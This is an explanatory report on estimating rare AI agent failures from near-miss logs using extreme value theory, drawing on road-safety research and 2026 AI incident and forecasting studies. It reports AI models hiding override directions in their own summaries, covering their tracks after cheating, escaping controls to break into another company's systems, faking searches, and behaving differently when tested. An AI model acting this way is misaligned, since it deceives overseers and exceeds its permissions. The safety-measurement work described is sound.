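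Shared causes are especially likely with AI agents because many copies of one model have the same flaws. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model wrote summaries of its own earlier work and inserted directions into them, such as to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries and disclosed them as one incident. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could also be one event or several, depending on how many separate test runs produced them.

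### Automatic records and voluntary reports

One way airlines collect near misses is flight-data monitoring, in which they download recordings from routine flights and use software to flag deviations, such as an approach that was too fast. This catches events the crew never noticed, and because airlines know how many flights they monitored, they can calculate how often each kind of deviation occurs. But a recording of speeds and altitudes may not explain why the crew flew that way.

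NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. The system collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. People who report promptly get some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. The reports can describe confusion, fatigue or a badly worded instruction. But the number of reports is a poor guide to how often incidents happen, because a rise may mean more danger or just more willingness to report.

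A log used to set a limit has to be mainly automatic, because it must include uneventful tasks too. For an AI agent, software that the agent can't alter should record it. Fried and Sabin describe models leaving instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimize this. Reports from people are still valuable for dangers that nobody thought to measure.

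### AI incident reporting in late 2026

Most of what the public knows about close calls with advanced AI comes from disclosures that companies chose to make. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that any employee may flag a suspected case for review. It plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days, cases needing a minor investigation within twelve, and complex cases after a longer period. A research lead at OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standards.

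An event also can't be disclosed until somebody notices it. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Anyone counting July's incidents in August would have missed it, so the most recent months in such a log will usually look safer than they were.

Mandatory reporting also has gaps. During an evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their intended controls, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and accessed limited private data. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organization, California officials said the breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities,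 but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. A threshold that excludes a real intrusion into another company will also exclude most near misses.

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends rules on what data developers must preserve, independent investigation of serious cases, and a pilot of legal protection for candid, early reports. Such protection would address Hoefer's concern that a frank account of what failed and when the company knew is also useful to anyone suing it. Matias and Zhang see a similar problem in New York's RAISE Act, which they think gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. They add that developers often can't observe failures in models that anyone can download, so reporting has to include the businesses that deploy those models.

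In October 2026, the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) addressed near misses in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that covers advanced agents in training and testing. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. The agencies ask organizations to set criteria and severity scores for both. According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs and creates channels for sharing near misses with the three agencies.

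These definitions do not quite fit the purpose of setting a limit. A control incident need not damage anything, so a company that places the harm boundary at real damage would class many control incidents as near misses. The guidance also excludes actions whose primary cause was an attacker's instructions. The server company would want to log those actions too, because taking too many servers offline will cause an outage regardless of who ordered it.

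Like the Agent Incident Registry, these regimes do not appear to record how many tasks, hours or test runs their near misses came from. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal notices about qualifying incidents. A near-miss log with a denominator would fit better under continuous sharing, since most of its entries describe tasks in which nothing went wrong. For now, a company that wants to use such data to set a limit has to collect the data itself.

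### Logs from tests

Before release, those data have to come from tests, which are only useful if the system behaves in them as it will in service. Williams and colleagues tested deployment simulation, a method for making such tests more realistic. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. As in the TCAS study, the situation stays fixed while one component changes, but here that component is the AI model rather than the safety device.

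The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results from real use. When the rate of a type of disallowed content, such as sexual material, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. A set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before did so in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was no better on the overall measure than simply assuming the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor, although it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories.

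The largest error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the real service, not from using older conversations. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The server engineers should therefore check how closely the replica's responses to the agent match the real server's, and whether their tasks are realistic.

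Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files, databases and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 internal coding sessions. When they gave this simulator aids such as the original session and the matching code, a judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, the figure was 11.6%. The researchers also strengthened the judge, but they had tuned the simulator against it, so a different judge might find more signs of simulation.

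Realism also matters because a model that recognizes a test may change its behavior. Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify records of GPT-5.2's work as tests or real use. It labelled about 99% or more of the runs from every conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This doesn't prove that a model acts on what it recognizes, but GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in its written reasoning far more often in tests of misaligned behavior than in real use. The researchers' monitors also judged such reasoning more likely to affect its decisions in those tests than in simulated deployments. If the server agent took fewer servers offline because it recognized the replica, the unenforced log would make it look safer than it is, even with no cap to distort the data. The engineers can check for this by comparing the replica's near-miss distribution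 with that from the first weeks of real work on the same kinds of task.

Deployment simulation provides the total number of conversations needed to calculate a failure rate, which public incident reports lack. But its graders record only whether a reply was bad, not how close an acceptable reply came to being bad. Williams and colleagues note that the method is unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

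## Estimating how often harm will occur from near misses

The standard tool for estimating how often harm will occur, using data on near misses, is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a set of data. Engineers use it to predict extreme waves and winds, and insurers use it for very large claims. The server engineers want to estimate how often a task will take 40% of the servers offline, using a log in which no task has done so.

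Extreme value theory estimates the value at 40% from only the largest of the 20,000 peaks. Fitting a curve, such as the bell-shaped normal distribution, to all the peaks would let the thousands of routine tasks near 3% largely determine the fit, and two curves that match those tasks equally well can differ by a factor of thousands at 40%.

### Block maxima and peaks over a threshold

The older version of the method uses block maxima. The engineers would divide the log into blocks of, say, 100 tasks and keep only the highest peak in each, which leaves 200 values. Let F(x) be the probability that one task's peak is no higher than *x*. If the tasks are independent, the probability that the highest of *n* peaks is no higher than *x* is F(x)ⁿ. Nobody knows F exactly, and small errors in F(x) become large errors in F(x)ⁿ when *n* is large.

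A theorem from the 1920s offers a way around this. Hewett, Fawcett and colleagues (2023), in *Using Extreme Value Theory to Evaluate the Leading Pedestrian Interval Road Safety Intervention*, compare it to the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution, almost whatever the distribution of the values themselves. Similarly, if the maxima of larger and larger blocks settle into a stable pattern after rescaling, that pattern must belong to a single family:

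G(x) = exp{−[1 + s(x − m)/b]^(−1/s)}

Here *m* sets the position of the curve, *b* its spread and *s* its shape, which determines how quickly the tail thins out. The maxima approach a limiting distribution for most common distributions, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

Block maxima waste data. If one block contains peaks of 25% and 28%, the engineers discard the 25%, while a quiet block contributes a peak of 8% that reveals little about outages. The alternative, peaks over a threshold, keeps every peak above a chosen level *u*. In 1975 the statistician James Pickands showed that, when *u* is high enough, the amounts by which values exceed it approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The probability that a task's peak X goes above some higher level L is then

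P(X > L) = p(1 + s(L − u)/w)^(−1/s)

where *p* is the share of tasks that exceed *u*, *w* is the scale, which measures how far the excesses spread, and *s* is the same shape as before. The formula multiplies the chance that a task exceeds *u* by the chance that such a task goes on to exceed L.

Liu and colleagues used this version for their Leeds junctions because earlier comparisons had favored it. One of these, *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (Zheng, Ismail and Meng, 2014), applied both methods to 4,189 lane changes. Researchers also use related methods to forecast rare failures of language models, with a straight line instead of the curve, and to constrain agents during training.

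### What the shape means

When the shape is zero, the formula becomes P(X > L) = p·e^(−(L − u)/w). Raising L by *w* points then divides the number of tasks that score above it by about 2.7, however high L already is.

If the shape s is positive, the tail thins out more and more slowly and has no end, so very large events are rare but more likely than the frequency of moderately large ones would suggest. If s is negative, the tail thins out faster and faster and ends at u + w/|s|, so the estimated probability of any larger value is zero.

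A share of servers can't exceed 100%, so the true distribution of peaks must have an upper limit. That limit could be as high as 100%, so it doesn't rule out outages at 40%.

### The outage estimates

For the server log, the engineers set *u* at 10%. 400 tasks exceeded it, so *p* is 0.02. The harm boundary *L* is 40%, so *L* − *u* is 30 points. Suppose the fitted scale is 3 points and the shape is 0.1. The term in brackets is then 1 + 0.1 × 30/3 = 2. Raising 2 to the power −10 gives 1/1,024, and multiplying by 0.02 gives about 19.5 outages per million tasks.

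| Shape | Tasks expected above 20% in the log | Tasks expected above 30% in the log | Outages per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7 | fewer than 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 2.4 | 19.5 |

With a shape of −0.1, the largest possible peak is 10 + 3/0.1, which is exactly 40%, so the estimate is zero.

The engineers can't use the log to tell these cases apart, because the three curves differ by only a handful of tasks in the range they can observe. When the shape is near zero, its standard error is about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of events above the threshold. For 400 events this is 0.05. If the best estimate of the shape were 0, the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.1, and the outage rate could be anything from zero to 19.5 per million.

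The table holds the scale *w* at 3 for simplicity. In a real fit, *w* would change with the shape *s*, because the average excess over the threshold is *w*/(1 − *s*) and the data determine that average fairly well. If the engineers keep the average at 3 points, a shape of 0.1 implies a scale of 2.7, and the estimate falls from 19.5 to about 11 per million, though the range of estimates is still wide.

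Even 19.5 is well below 150 per million, the upper bound that follows from counting zero outages in 20,000 tasks, so the near misses have added information. Unlike the bound from counting, however, the lower figure depends on the curve remaining valid all the way to 40%.

More data would make the estimate much more precise. With half a million tasks, about 10,000 would exceed 10%, and the standard error of the shape would fall to 0.01. If the scale were still fixed at 3, an estimated shape of 0 would then imply between 0.3 and 2.2 outages per million tasks.

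An estimate of exactly zero is especially suspect. It means that the fitted curve ends before the harm boundary, which is no evidence that anything would stop the agent from reaching it. When Liu and colleagues pooled their simulated conflicts for one junction, the fitted curve ended at a time to collision of about 0.2 seconds, short of the zero that marks a crash. It therefore predicted no crashes, although the junction had recorded two in three years.

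### Choosing and checking the threshold

The formula is accurate only for a high enough threshold, and the theory doesn't determine how high. Setting the threshold too low biases the estimate by including routine events that follow a different pattern, while setting it too high leaves too few events for a stable estimate.

Analysts usually check the threshold *u* by plotting the average excess over *u* for many values of *u*. Above a suitable threshold, this average should follow a straight line. The line is flat if the shape parameter is zero, rises if it is positive and falls if it is negative. Analysts also refit the curve at higher and higher thresholds to find where the shape parameter stops changing. Some take the top 5%, 10% or 12% of the data instead of using plots.

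The server log shows how much the choice can matter. The 2,000 tasks above 7% exceed it by 2.1 points on average, and the 400 tasks above 10% exceed that by 3. If the engineers assumed a shape of zero, a threshold of 7% would give 0.014 outages per million and a threshold of 10% would give 0.9, about 65 times as many. The rise in the average from 2.1 to 3 is a warning that 7% is too low, that the shape is positive, or both. To find out, the engineers would have to see whether the average keeps rising above 10%, where they have fewer and fewer tasks. (The same problem affects the earlier calculation from a log with a 10% cap, which fitted a curve from 7% upwards and predicted 27 tasks above 15%. With a threshold of 10% and a scale of 3, the figure is about 76.)

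Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold approach*, tested ways to make the choice of threshold less arbitrary. They used 11 hours of video of rear-end conflicts at three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, and measured closeness by post-encroachment time. Their method fits an ordinary curve to the conflicts on the safe side of the threshold and a generalized Pareto curve to the rest, and estimates the threshold together with both curves. They tried five types of ordinary curve and compared the results with two existing ways to choose a threshold.

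The differences were largest at a junction with ten recorded crashes in three years.

| Method of choosing the threshold | Predicted crashes per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the plots by eye | 357.2 | 24.6 to 1,267.8 |
| Taking a fixed share of conflicts, adjusted for traffic | 198.8 | 47.3 to 647.9 |
| Joint estimate, gamma curve for ordinary conflicts | 130.5 | 3.1 to 578.4 |
| Joint estimate, lognormal curve for ordinary conflicts | 3.5 | 0.0 to 37.9 |
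| Crash records | 3.3 | 1.6 to 6.1 |

The lognormal version also came close at the other two junctions. It predicted 5.3 crashes a year at one, where 4.7 were recorded, and 0.0 at the other, where 0.3 were recorded. It fitted the conflict data best of the five joint versions, so an analyst could have chosen it from the five without seeing crash records.

The close match at the first junction must be partly luck, though, because the interval of 0 to 38 crashes a year is so wide. The estimated threshold there was about 1.6 seconds, slightly longer than the average post-encroachment time, so the method probably classed more than half of the conflicts as extreme. The theory is about rare events, so it gives little reason to expect the formula to hold for so large a share of the data.

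Analysts should report the server agent's outage estimate at several plausible thresholds, such as 10%, 12% and 15%. If the estimates are similar, the choice of threshold matters little, but if they differ by a factor of 65, the stated uncertainty should include that factor.

### Comparing predictions with crash records

Road safety is a good place to test the method because researchers can compare its predictions with recorded crashes. *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) introduced the approach for right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. The researchers predicted crash rates from eight hours of observation per site and compared them with several years of crash records. The prediction fell within the 95% interval around the recorded crash rate at seven of 12 sites, while exact predictions would have done so at about 11.

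The observation periods were very short. In a simulation, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that three to six weeks of observing near misses would give about the same precision as four years of crash counts. This time saving is the method's main attraction, but the simulation measured random error and could not show whether the curve was right for real crashes.

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) used a driving simulator, where crashes hurt nobody and were fairly common. One hundred drivers completed 1,287 overtaking maneuvers on a two-lane road, and nine ended in head-on collisions. The researchers left out the collisions and fitted a curve to the 463 passes that ended with less than 1.5 seconds to collision with the oncoming vehicle. Their preferred model gave a collision probability of 1.95% for such close passes, compared with an observed rate of 1.91%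 (nine collisions in 472 passes).

This is a fair test, because the model predicted events that the researchers had withheld from it. However, nine collisions are compatible with any true probability from 0.7% to 3.1%, so the test could not have detected a moderate error. The prediction for rear-end collisions was also close, at 0.33% against 0.41%. But it rested on two collisions, and the researchers had rescaled the data in a way that improved the predictions.

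The extrapolation in the simulator study was also short. About one close pass in 50 ended in a collision, whereas with a shape of zero, only about one in 22,000 server tasks that pass 10% would reach 40%. A small error in the shape matters far more over the longer distance. The standard error of the shape was 0.05 in both cases, but it had little effect on accuracy in the simulator study.

The Leeds predictions by Liu and colleagues are a harder test because they concern real crashes. Fitting a separate curve to each simulated hour and averaging the results produced five matches out of five, while fitting a single curve to the same simulated conflicts, pooled across hours, produced three. At one junction with one recorded crash a year, the separate fits gave 1.79 and the pooled fit gave 0.01. At another, with 2.67 recorded crashes a year, they gave 4.25 and 2.11.

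Averaging tends to raise predictions, because overestimating the shape can multiply a predicted rate many times, while underestimating it by the same amount can at most reduce the rate to zero. One high estimate among five can therefore dominate the average. This may have raised some predictions that would otherwise have been close to zero, so the perfect score is weaker support for the method than it seems.

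Together, these studies show that near misses can give a crash rate of about the right size, but also that reasonable analysts using the same data can get estimates that differ by a factor of 100. None of the studies used near misses from an AI agent, so we can't assume that the server calculation, which uses the same mathematics, is even as accurate as the crash estimates.

### Near misses that come in clusters

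The formula for the standard error assumes independent events, so clusters of related near misses make the resulting intervals too narrow.

Hewett and colleagues measured the effect at 15 junctions in a North American city, eight of which had begun to give pedestrians a five-second head start over turning cars. At one junction, 17,467 observations passed the threshold. The researchers then kept only one value per event, ending an event after ten consecutive observations below the threshold, which left 107 values. The 95% interval for the shape parameter widened from (−0.24, −0.13) to (−0.59, −0.11).

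They acknowledge that their grouping rule may have discarded more data than necessary. They prefer to keep all the observations and model how strongly each extreme value depends on the one before it. At the same junction, this made the interval for the head start's effect about twice as wide as when they ignored the dependence.

If the 400 large peaks in the server log came from only 100 separate causes, the standard error of the shape would be about 0.1 instead of 0.05. The 95% interval would then extend to a shape of 0.2, which gives 82 outages per million. That is four times the previous upper figure and much closer to the simple bound of 150.

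### Changing conditions

Using a single curve also assumes that the danger follows the same pattern throughout the log. Suppose half of the 400 large peaks come from routine updates, with a scale of 2 points, and half from emergency repairs, with a scale of 4. The average excess is still 3 points. With a shape of zero, a single curve gives 0.9 outages per million, but separate curves give 5.5, almost all of them from emergency repairs. An analyst who fitted the shape to the mixed data would probably get a positive value, which would recover some of the difference by accident.

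The remedy is to fit the groups separately or let the scale depend on conditions. Hewett and colleagues used w = e^(β₀ + β₁t), where *t* is 0 before the new signal timing and 1 after it. A negative β₁ means that the most dangerous encounters became less extreme. Cavadas and colleagues let the position of their curve depend on the speed of the vehicle ahead, the gap in oncoming traffic, the bend of the road and the driver's gender, and found that this improved the fit. The server engineers could use job type, traffic volume or agent version.

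Each added condition makes the estimates from the 400 events less precise. The shape is the hardest number to estimate, so researchers often hold it constant and let the scale vary, as Yue and colleagues did.

The observed conditions must also represent the period that the prediction covers. Liu and colleagues simulated the weekday morning peak and scaled the result up to all the hours in a year, including nights and weekends. That should make the predictions too high, so their agreement with the crash records may come partly from errors that cancel out. For the server agent, a log from a quiet month could easily make the predictions too low.

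### Whether the tail continues to the harm boundary

All of these estimates assume that the process that produces the near misses would also produce the harm. Songchitruksa and Tarko call this the key implicit assumption of extreme value theory in their longer 2004 report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*. They say the process must be smooth enough to extrapolate to levels that nobody has observed, and add that nobody had proposed a credible alternative.

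Their own data had this kind of complication. Some short gaps occurred when a driver ran a red light or started early, and others when a queue backed up into the junction and cars crept across each other's paths. The queuing cars had equally short post-encroachment times but much lower speeds. Keeping these events might overestimate the danger, but removing them would make a congested junction look safe. To identify sites where queues might be distorting the data, the researchers used the time each car spent in the shared area as a stand-in for its speed.

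Sometimes a lack of smoothness is visible in the data. In the rule-based simulator that Liu and colleagues tested, times to collision bunched around several separate values. The fitted shapes were below −1 at four of the five junctions, where the standard fitting method is unreliable, and the researchers treated those predictions as invalid. A server agent that always works in batches of 5%, 10% or 20% would produce similar bunching, and the engineers should look for it before they fit anything.

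A break beyond the largest observed peak is worse because the log contains no sign of it. With a shape of zero and a scale of 3, the highest of the 20,000 peaks would typically be about 28%, so the last 12 percentage points before an outage are extrapolated. Suppose that once in 100,000 tasks the agent misreads a list and shuts down every server. This adds ten outages per million tasks to the curve's estimate of 0.9, but a log of 20,000 tasks has an 82% chance of containing no such event. Conversely, if the agent reliably stops when alarms begin at 30%, the curve will predict outages that never happen.

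The engineers can investigate part of this gap by giving the agent difficult jobs in the replica, so that it more often passes 30%, and recording what it does next. They should exclude these runs when estimating *p*, since the jobs are not a sample of ordinary work. The tests could show that the agent behaves differently near the boundary, but they would probably not reveal the misread list, which is unrelated to how hard the job is. The bound of 150 outages per million allows for that failure because it makes no assumption about the tail, so the engineers should report it next to the lower estimate from the curve.

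## Forecasting a language model's rare failures

Language-model developers have the server engineers' problem on a larger scale. A typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send billions a day. Jones and colleagues use near misses to extrapolate from the smaller number to the larger. Researchers have compared these forecasts, unlike the outage estimates for the invented server agent, with what real models did on much larger sets of prompts.

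### From test prompts to a forecast

The developer starts by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability *p* that the model will produce the harmful output. Most values of *p* crowd near zero and none can exceed 1, which makes them awkward to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each one to a score:

t = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.001 becomes −1.9, 0.5 becomes 0.4 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so a forecast on this scale never corresponds to a probability above 1.

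Next, the developer ranks the scores and works out S(t), the share of prompts that score above *t*. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score has a share of about 1 in 1,000, the second highest about 2 in 1,000, and so on. The developer then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores only:

log S = at + b

To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, the developer extends the line to log S = log(1/n) and converts the score there back to a probability. This method applies the tail formula used for the server log to the converted scores, with the shape fixed at zero. Fixing the shape avoids estimating it from ten numbers, but the forecast will be wrong if the real tail bends.

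Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives the line log S = −2t − 9. For one prompt in 1,000, log S is −6.9, so *t* is about −1.05 and *p* is about 6%.

| Number of prompts | Score that one prompt in that many exceeds | Probability of harm at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.05 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 41% |
| 100,000 | 1.26 | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.41 | 91% |

Only the first row is within the range of the test. A developer who saw no prompt with more than a 6% risk of producing harm would learn that a million prompts will probably include one that nearly always does.

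The line also gives the share of prompts above any chosen risk. Here, about one prompt in 17,000 has a risk above 50%. The aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers every prompt once, can be calculated from the same line. If the line holds for the riskiest 1% of prompts, the average risk is about 0.00025 per prompt, so 10,000 prompts have a 92% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. This is higher than the 41% for the worst single prompt because many small risks add up.

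### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the tests by Jones and colleagues concerned instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts that asked for the instructions in different ways. They measured the risk in four Anthropic models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, or of a key word within it.

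They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts, then checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the converted scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
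|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen risk, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The bell curve did especially badly on the share of risky prompts, because the routine scores determined its shape. It also underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, even though 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so most forecasts were fairly good and a minority of very large errors raised the average. Larger tests improved accuracy, and 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when the method used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

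A smaller experiment allowed for different wordings of the harmful answer. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained the key word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would have a risk above 50%.

They also tested misaligned choices, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions for jobs such as sales or medical advice. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option gained it power, kept it from being shut down or moved its data elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test had raised that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Answering a questionnaire is also very different from acting on real servers, and the researchers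 doubt that such answers carry over to open-ended prompts.

None of these forecasts covered more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the later ones. Real attackers, however, adjust their prompts to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

### Why forecasts can be far too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts from real users. They took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, six from the Qwen3 family and five from Gemma 3.

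The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The real worst-case probability was 8 to 46 times the forecast for the Qwen3 models and 5 to 246 times for the Gemma 3 models. Larger models were not consistently more or less predictable. These figures are unfavorable to the method because they come from tests of only 44 prompts, and each is a model's typical error at the deployment size where its forecast did worst. Still, a developer can't tell in advance whether a forecast will be badly wrong.

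Schwarzer and Niekum split the error into three parts. One is noise from using only ten scores, which remains even if the tail is perfectly straight. It also tends to make forecasts too high, because the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, while its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,800. The fitted line therefore rises too fast. Other ways of assigning shares to the ranked scores can remove this bias, but not the random variation around it.

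Curvature also contributes to forecast error. If scores level off among rarer prompts, a straight line overshoots them, and if they climb increasingly fast, it falls short. Both errors can occur within one data set. For four of five scores that Schwarzer and Niekum calculated from WildChat conversations, including reply length and rated toxicity, the forecasts were too high on average. For one of those four, a score close to the offensive-word score, forecasts were too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000, so they did not steadily improve as the test grew.

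The last part comes from rare kinds of input that the test set lacks. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 61% chance of containing no such prompt, while a million real prompts would include about 500. If the test misses them, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the line through those scores could be perfectly straight but useless for forecasting. The server agent's misread list has the same problem. A better curve can't solve it if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the trick.

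### Training a model to be forecastable

A better forecasting method can't supply missing information, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They also add a penalty that keeps the model's ordinary behavior close to the original.

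Training could also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. When the researchers trained without a safeguard and with one fixed split, the forecast error fell, but the highest probability of a leaked secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

In the main language-model test, a password game, the model's standing instructions contain a password it must never reveal, and each prompt tries to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords held back from training, the method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, and the typical forecast error fell from a factor of more than 50 to a factor of about 2. Training the model only to leak less made leaks about as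 rare as the method did, but reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

In a gridworld, a simple simulated maze, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps that appeared in only 0.15% of layouts. The new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward, which reduced it 15-fold. With a correction fitted to the forecasts afterwards, the reductions grew to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

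Both settings were built so that the original forecast would fail, which leaves more room for improvement than a developer might find in practice. Results on real toxic prompts were much weaker. The first attempts damaged the models so badly that most of their replies consisted of asterisks. Another version, designed to change the model as little as possible, left its ordinary replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and so the error itself by a factor of 1.8.

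Training against a risk score can also make the score unreliable, since the model may learn to lower it without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word fragment of a reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. That is reassuring for this game, but nobody has tried the method on a model above 8 billion parameters or on an agent with real tools. Because retraining changes the model, its developer would also need a new near-miss log before choosing a limit.

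### Measuring rare risks directly

Several other methods published in 2026 make rare failures easier to observe, so less extrapolation is needed. They are designed for different questions, and most concern a single prompt.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that one given prompt will produce a harmful reply. They build an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample replies from that version, and correct for the change. If Q(x) is the probability of reply *x* from the unsafe version and P(x) its probability from the original, the estimate from *k* replies is

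p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(x) P(x)/Q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if a judging model classes the reply as harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that the unsafe version gives 10,000 times as often as the original counts as only 1/10,000 of a harmful reply.

This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The technique requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge, and the researchers tested it only on single replies from fairly small models that do not reason before answering.

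Their results show that testing one reply per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. On the 313 harmful requests in the public StrongREJECT suite, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose the most likely words. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Harmless-looking changes in wording also had large effects. For Phi-4, one request had an estimated risk of about one in a million, while a paraphrase of it had a risk of 19%. The lowest estimates are hard to verify, since 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a risk of one in a million, but the paraphrases with high estimates did produce harmful answers quickly under ordinary sampling.

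Angell and colleagues then used the risks of 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. This was easier than the earlier forecasts because the larger group was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one, and the random split probably put paraphrases of the same request in both.

A developer who distrusts estimates can compute a guaranteed lower bound on the risk. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat all possible replies to a prompt as a tree that branches at every word fragment. Their program searches the branches most likely to turn harmful and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The true risk can't be lower than this sum, however many harmful replies the search misses, provided that the harm classifier is right and that a reply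 that becomes harmful stays harmful.

Each experiment took about an hour on one high-end processor. For a request to Phi-4 about the ingredients of an explosive, the search gave a guaranteed lower bound on the risk of about 2 in 100 trillion. Ordinary sampling with the same small amount of computing gave an upper bound of 26%. The true risk could be anywhere between the two, and that range is too wide to help in choosing a limit. A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe, but a safety case needs an upper bound, which the search doesn't provide.

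Outside testers usually can't see a model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to individual words. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and replies. It measures how often a model produces an extremely long or repetitive reply, which wastes computing power. RareTrap starts with random prompts, keeps the 10% with the worst replies, and makes small changes to those to generate new prompts, so each round starts from a more extreme group. It then multiplies the shares of prompts that pass each round to get the overall rate.

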